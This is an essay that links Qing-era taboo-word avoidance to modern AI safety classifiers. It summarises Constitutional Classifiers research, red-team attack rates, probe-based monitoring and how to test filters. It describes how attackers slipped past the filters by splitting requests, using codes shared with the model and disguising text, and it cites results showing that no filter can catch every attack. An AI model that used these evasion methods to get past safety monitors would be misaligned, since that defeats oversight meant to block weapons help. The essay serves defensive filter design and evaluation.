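Publishers avoided the four words as they would an emperor's name. Adamek reports that they wrote sound-alikes (彝 for *yi*, 鹵 for *lu*, 敵 for *di*) or left an empty space. The Yongzheng emperor's edict of 1733 condemned both methods for implying that the Manchus were barbarians. The English summary of Huang and Wu's *Textual Avoidance of the Taboo Terms Hulu and Yidi* (2024) dates the edict to 1723, but the Chinese summary gives the eleventh year of Yongzheng's reign, which was 1733, as does Adamek.

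After the edict, an empty space in place of the emperor's name showed respect, but one in place of *yi* suggested that the publisher thought the emperor a barbarian. To tell respect from insult, a censor had to know which word was missing and guess why.

The practice continued anyway. In 1777 the Qianlong emperor reprimanded the editors of his imperial library over two older books that mentioned the Jurchens and the Mongols. According to the Chinese summary of *Textual Avoidance of the Taboo Terms Hulu and Yidi*, he objected that they had improperly changed *yi* and *di*. In the English summary, he complains that they had failed to remove the words, which fits the edict of 1733 less well. Chen Yuan later found many "barbarian" characters replaced or deleted in a history that Qing scholars had reconstructed around 1775. Adamek suggests that the emperors secretly liked the avoidance they condemned,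 or that officials were too frightened to stop.

The dictionary compiler Wang Xihou died in 1777 for the opposite offence, writing imperial names in full. The Qing code prescribed only 40 blows with a bamboo stick for doing this by mistake in a work not addressed to the throne. By 1767, the official Chen Hongmou had used a taboo-breaking name for many years without being punished.

Some writers were executed for words that were not taboo. In 1755 Hu Zhongzao wrote a line of poetry in which "muddy" came directly before "clear" (*qing*, 清), which was also the name of the dynasty. The Qianlong emperor read it as a political statement, and Hu was beheaded along with members of his family. Adamek calls the poem simple and non-political. If he is right, this was a false alarm that no list of forbidden characters would have produced.

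A censor who judges meaning can catch what a list of banned words misses, but writers can no longer tell in advance what is safe to write. The operator of a modern filter can reduce this problem by writing down the criteria and measuring how often the filter misapplies them.

### Reading the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how developers at the AI company Anthropic write a "constitution" that defines permitted and forbidden content, use it to generate artificial examples, and train classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's question, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. If the rules change, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples. To limit false alarms, they also use large collections of harmless questions and answers.

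These classifiers were meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic and increased computation by 23 per cent.

Their main weakness was that the second classifier saw the answer without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that people could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had read the question. As a harmless example, if a user and a model agree to call pears "round fruit", the answer never mentions pears.

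Cunningham and colleagues replaced the question classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the question and then rereads it with each new part of the answer. They then used the exchange classifier alone, without the one that saw only answers.

To compare the systems, they paid people to try to make them answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

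| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Cost (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.19 |

The exchange classifier's advantage over the older system could be luck. If both were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, there would be about a one-in-four chance that the exchange classifier had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier also took longer to break with the most serious attacks, which worked on all eight questions. Attackers found four of these against the older system, after an average of 27 hours, and only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

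These figures do not measure recall, the share of disguised texts that a classifier catches. Attackers send thousands of failed variations of an idea, so the share of queries that succeed depends on the attackers' methods as well as on the filter. To measure recall, an operator needs a fixed collection of disguised texts.

### Making the check cheaper

The third system in the table uses less computing because a small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier needs about a third as much computing as the larger one, and passes on about a tenth of the traffic. If the larger classifier needed 100 units of computing to check all the traffic, the pair would need about 33 + 10 = 43. Newer models and more efficient software account for the rest of the saving.

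The first classifier never refuses anything itself, so the operator can make it very sensitive without annoying users. It must be sensitive because the second classifier checks only what the first one flags.

In the next version, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe for the first check. A probe does not read the text at all. It uses activations, the numbers that the protected model computes anyway while writing. For each token *t*, the probe calculates

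p_t = σ(w · a_t + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where a_t is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the number *b*. The function σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation costs very little because the activations already exist.

A single word could produce a misleadingly high score, so during training the developers average the scores over several neighbouring tokens. This teaches the probe to respond to passages that look forbidden throughout. Suppose four tokens score −3, −2, 6 and −3. The third alone would give a probability of 99.8 per cent, but the average is −0.5, which gives 38 per cent. If the scores are −3, 3, 4 and 4, the average is 2, which gives 88 per cent.

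The developers also give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the decision. Otherwise the probe might learn to flag the harmless openings of answers that later turn harmful.

In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange, and the probe and a separate classifier together check the ones it flags. This takes less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier uses. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with the older system's rate of 0.38 per cent. Some of those flags may be correct, so the system wrongly flagged at most 0.05 per cent of the traffic.

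Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new systems, and none found a method that made the finished one answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. It may still be breakable, since experts outside the paid programme found such methods against the earlier two-classifier system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### How do classifiers handle the three methods?

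Cunningham and colleagues group attacks by whether they hide the request or the answer, so their results do not show how well the classifiers handle each of substitution, omission and blanking. The closest evidence comes from tests of general-purpose language models as moderators, and specialised classifiers may do better than these models.

Substitution by sound is difficult, at least for the older models that Yang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues tested. The difficulty of substitution by meaning depends more on where the substitute comes from. An exchange classifier can use a definition that the user gives in the question, but it must already have learned an alias that circulates on social media.

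*SinoGlyphBench* is the closest test for damaged characters. Split characters and look-alikes often misled the models it tested, but it does not specifically cover missing strokes. A table that restores incomplete characters can help a classifier too, if the classifier also receives the original text.

A classifier may handle blanks better than a blocklist does, because it does not always need the missing word. A recipe that says "peel the ___, remove the core and poach it in red wine" still explains how to poach a pear. If the missing word is the whole answer, as in "The fruit was a ___", the text conveys almost nothing, so there is little to block. The hard cases are in between, such as a story about "a certain official" whom only some readers can identify. None of the tests described so far measured how well classifiers handle these cases.

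Disguise can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions in two disguised forms. It answered 74.2 per cent correctly without a disguise, 49 per cent with one disguise and 32.3 per cent with the other. A Han official's writing did not get worse in this way when he wrote *guo* for *bang*. The difference between the two disguises suggests, however, that attackers may find others that reduce accuracy less.

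### What no filter can decide

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can always decide correctly whether a text breaks a rule about meaning. Their first argument comes from the theory of computation. A model can write programs, and what a program does is part of what the text conveys. Suppose the rule is that no program may ever print the word "pear", and the model writes a program that runs a long calculation and prints "pear" when it finishes. To apply the rule, the filter must determine whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine this for every program.

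Their second argument is that if a user and a model share a code that the filter cannot decode, the encoded answer may look like a meaningless string. The third is that a user can combine several permitted answers into something forbidden. The filter would have to judge all of those answers together, including any from other conversations or services.

The first argument rules out only a filter that is right about every possible text. An operator who accepts some errors can block every program the filter cannot check, though this causes more false alarms. A filter can likewise block text it cannot read. The third argument is harder to answer, because each part may be harmless and useful, and the provider may never see the others.

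*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a related result for filters with limited computing power, whereas Turing's result holds however much time the filter has. It shows that for some models, anyone can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell apart from harmless ones. Refusing unreadable prompts would not help, because the harmful prompts look just like harmless ones. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the output is computationally intractable.

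The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that certain problems take a very long time to solve. For prompts, an attacker locks the request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. Such a puzzle can exist because operators usually want a filter that uses less computation than the model. The exchange classifier, for example, was built on a small Claude model and guarded a much larger one.

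How much this matters in practice is less certain. The proofs show that such models and prompts exist, but not how often people could use them against a particular service. They also concern filters that work from outside the model, so they do not directly apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations. A probe could still miss a harmful request for other reasons.

The impossibility results are also a poor guide to the disguises Chinese writers used. Ordinary readers had to be able to understand a taboo substitute, and the same is true of a coded restaurant review. If people can understand a text without a secret key or a long calculation, neither cryptography nor Turing's theorem rules out a program that understands it too. The results apply mainly when a user gets the model to help with the disguise.

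### Where a word list is enough

A word list is enough if the obvious substitute for a listed word would satisfy the rule, because the rule is then about the word's form rather than its meaning.

| What the operator wants to keep out | Obvious substitute | Is the operator satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words in a children's app | "Sugar!" | Yes |
| A rival's brand name in an advertisement | "Other brands" | Usually |
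| Stock phrases in fiction | A fresher phrase | Yes |
| The name of someone who has asked not to be named | "A local mayor" | Only if readers cannot identify him |
| A false story about a named person | The same story with a nickname | No |
| A memorised passage from a book | The passage with a few words changed | No |

In the first three cases, a person who rewords the text is doing what the operator wants, as under the naming taboo. The operator does not need to detect synonyms, but still has to deal with accidental matches and perhaps altered spellings.

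Whether a filter should match words or judge meaning depends on the complaint. If someone objects to seeing his name in a chatbot's answers, adding it to a blocklist does what he asks. If he objects that a description reveals who he is, the filter has to consider what readers can work out from it. If he objects to a false accusation, as Jonathan Turley did, blocking his name also removes true statements about him.

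When only the form matters, the operator can replace the word and let the answer continue. A false alarm then changes one word instead of blocking the whole answer. Replacement is usually better than deletion, as a Chinese joke illustrates. The industrialist Sheng Xuanhuai (1849–1916) received a ham from Xuanwei, labelled *Xuan tui* (宣腿). His servant could not say *xuan*, which was part of his master's name, so he left it out and announced, in Adamek's translation, "Somebody has bestowed a leg upon You."

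A word list is still useful when the rule is about meaning. It is fast, the operator can see exactly which entry caused a block, and it can enforce a temporary decision within minutes, while a classifier would need new instructions or training. But a match should only send the text on for a closer check, unless nearly every use of the word is forbidden.

### Testing a layered filter

A layered filter combines a list, restoration and a classifier. Its results depend on how the operator connects them. Suppose that a widened list catches 80 per cent of disguised texts and flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, while a classifier catches 90 per cent and flags 0.1 per cent. If their errors are independent, the two possible arrangements give very different results:

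| Rule for blocking | Recall | False-alarm rate | Ordinary answers blocked per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 98% | 1.1% | About 11,000 |
| Both must agree | 72% | 0.001% | About 10 |

The list and the classifier will probably not make independent errors, since an unusual allusion may escape both. In the worst case, the list catches nothing that the classifier misses, and the first arrangement catches 90 per cent, the same as the classifier alone. Testers should therefore measure the complete filter as well as each layer.

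Operators can use harmless text to test whether a classifier catches workarounds. They can write a rule that forbids any discussion of pears, give it to the classifier, and collect sentences that use each kind of workaround to discuss pears. This tests the detection method, but operators must still check the classifier on the content it is meant to stop.

| Kind of text | Example | Layer most likely to catch it |
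|---|---|---|
| No disguise | "Poach the pear" | List |
| Substitution by sound | "Poach the pair" | Sound matching, then classifier |
| Substitution by meaning | "Poach the round fruit" | Classifier |
| Omission within a character | 利 for 梨, "pear", without its lower half | Component table, then classifier |
| Blanking | "Poach the ___" after a question about pears | Classifier with the question |
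| None of the three methods | A description spread over several sentences | Classifier |

The most important precaution is to keep the test material away from the people who design the filter. Splitting the examples at random is not enough, because the same expression may appear in both the design and test sets, especially in a collection as repetitive as Wan and colleagues' reviews. The designers could instead work with apples and plums while the testers use pears. A harder test could also withhold a whole kind of change, such as missing components, to see how the filter handles a change its designers did not expect.

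People who do not know how the filter works should write the disguised sentences, and other people should try to read them. A sentence that nobody understands should not count as a miss, because it conveys nothing. About 400 different examples of each kind of disguise would be a reasonable start. If the filter catches 90 per cent of the examples of one kind, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. An overall average would be misleading, since a filter could score well on a collection of mostly sound-alikes while missing every blank.

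Measuring false alarms requires a much larger sample because they should be rare. If a filter flags none of *n* randomly chosen ordinary answers, the testers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. They need 6,000 answers without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.05 per cent, and 37,500 to show that it is below 0.008 per cent, the rate at which half the blocks were correct in the earlier example.

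The random sample should come from real use, with the users' consent. A second, smaller collection should contain text that the filter is likely to flag by mistake, such as "pearl", "a pair of shoes", fill-in exercises and letters with a space for the recipient's name. Testers should report the two results separately, because the first estimates how often users will meet a false alarm, and designers can use the second to find what to repair.

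Every version of the filter should check the same saved answers. If the model wrote new answers for each test, a change in the results might come from the model rather than the filter.

Finally, the testers should replay the saved answers at the speed at which the model wrote them, and measure both the delay and the amount of forbidden text that gets through. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the classifier checks them in groups of 20, the first token of each group waits 0.4 seconds, plus the time for the check. If the service shows tokens immediately, the reader doesn't wait but may see 20 or more forbidden tokens before the filter reacts. The testers should report the delay for the slowest answers as well as the median, because when only a tenth of the traffic goes to the larger classifier, the median will not show how long those users wait.
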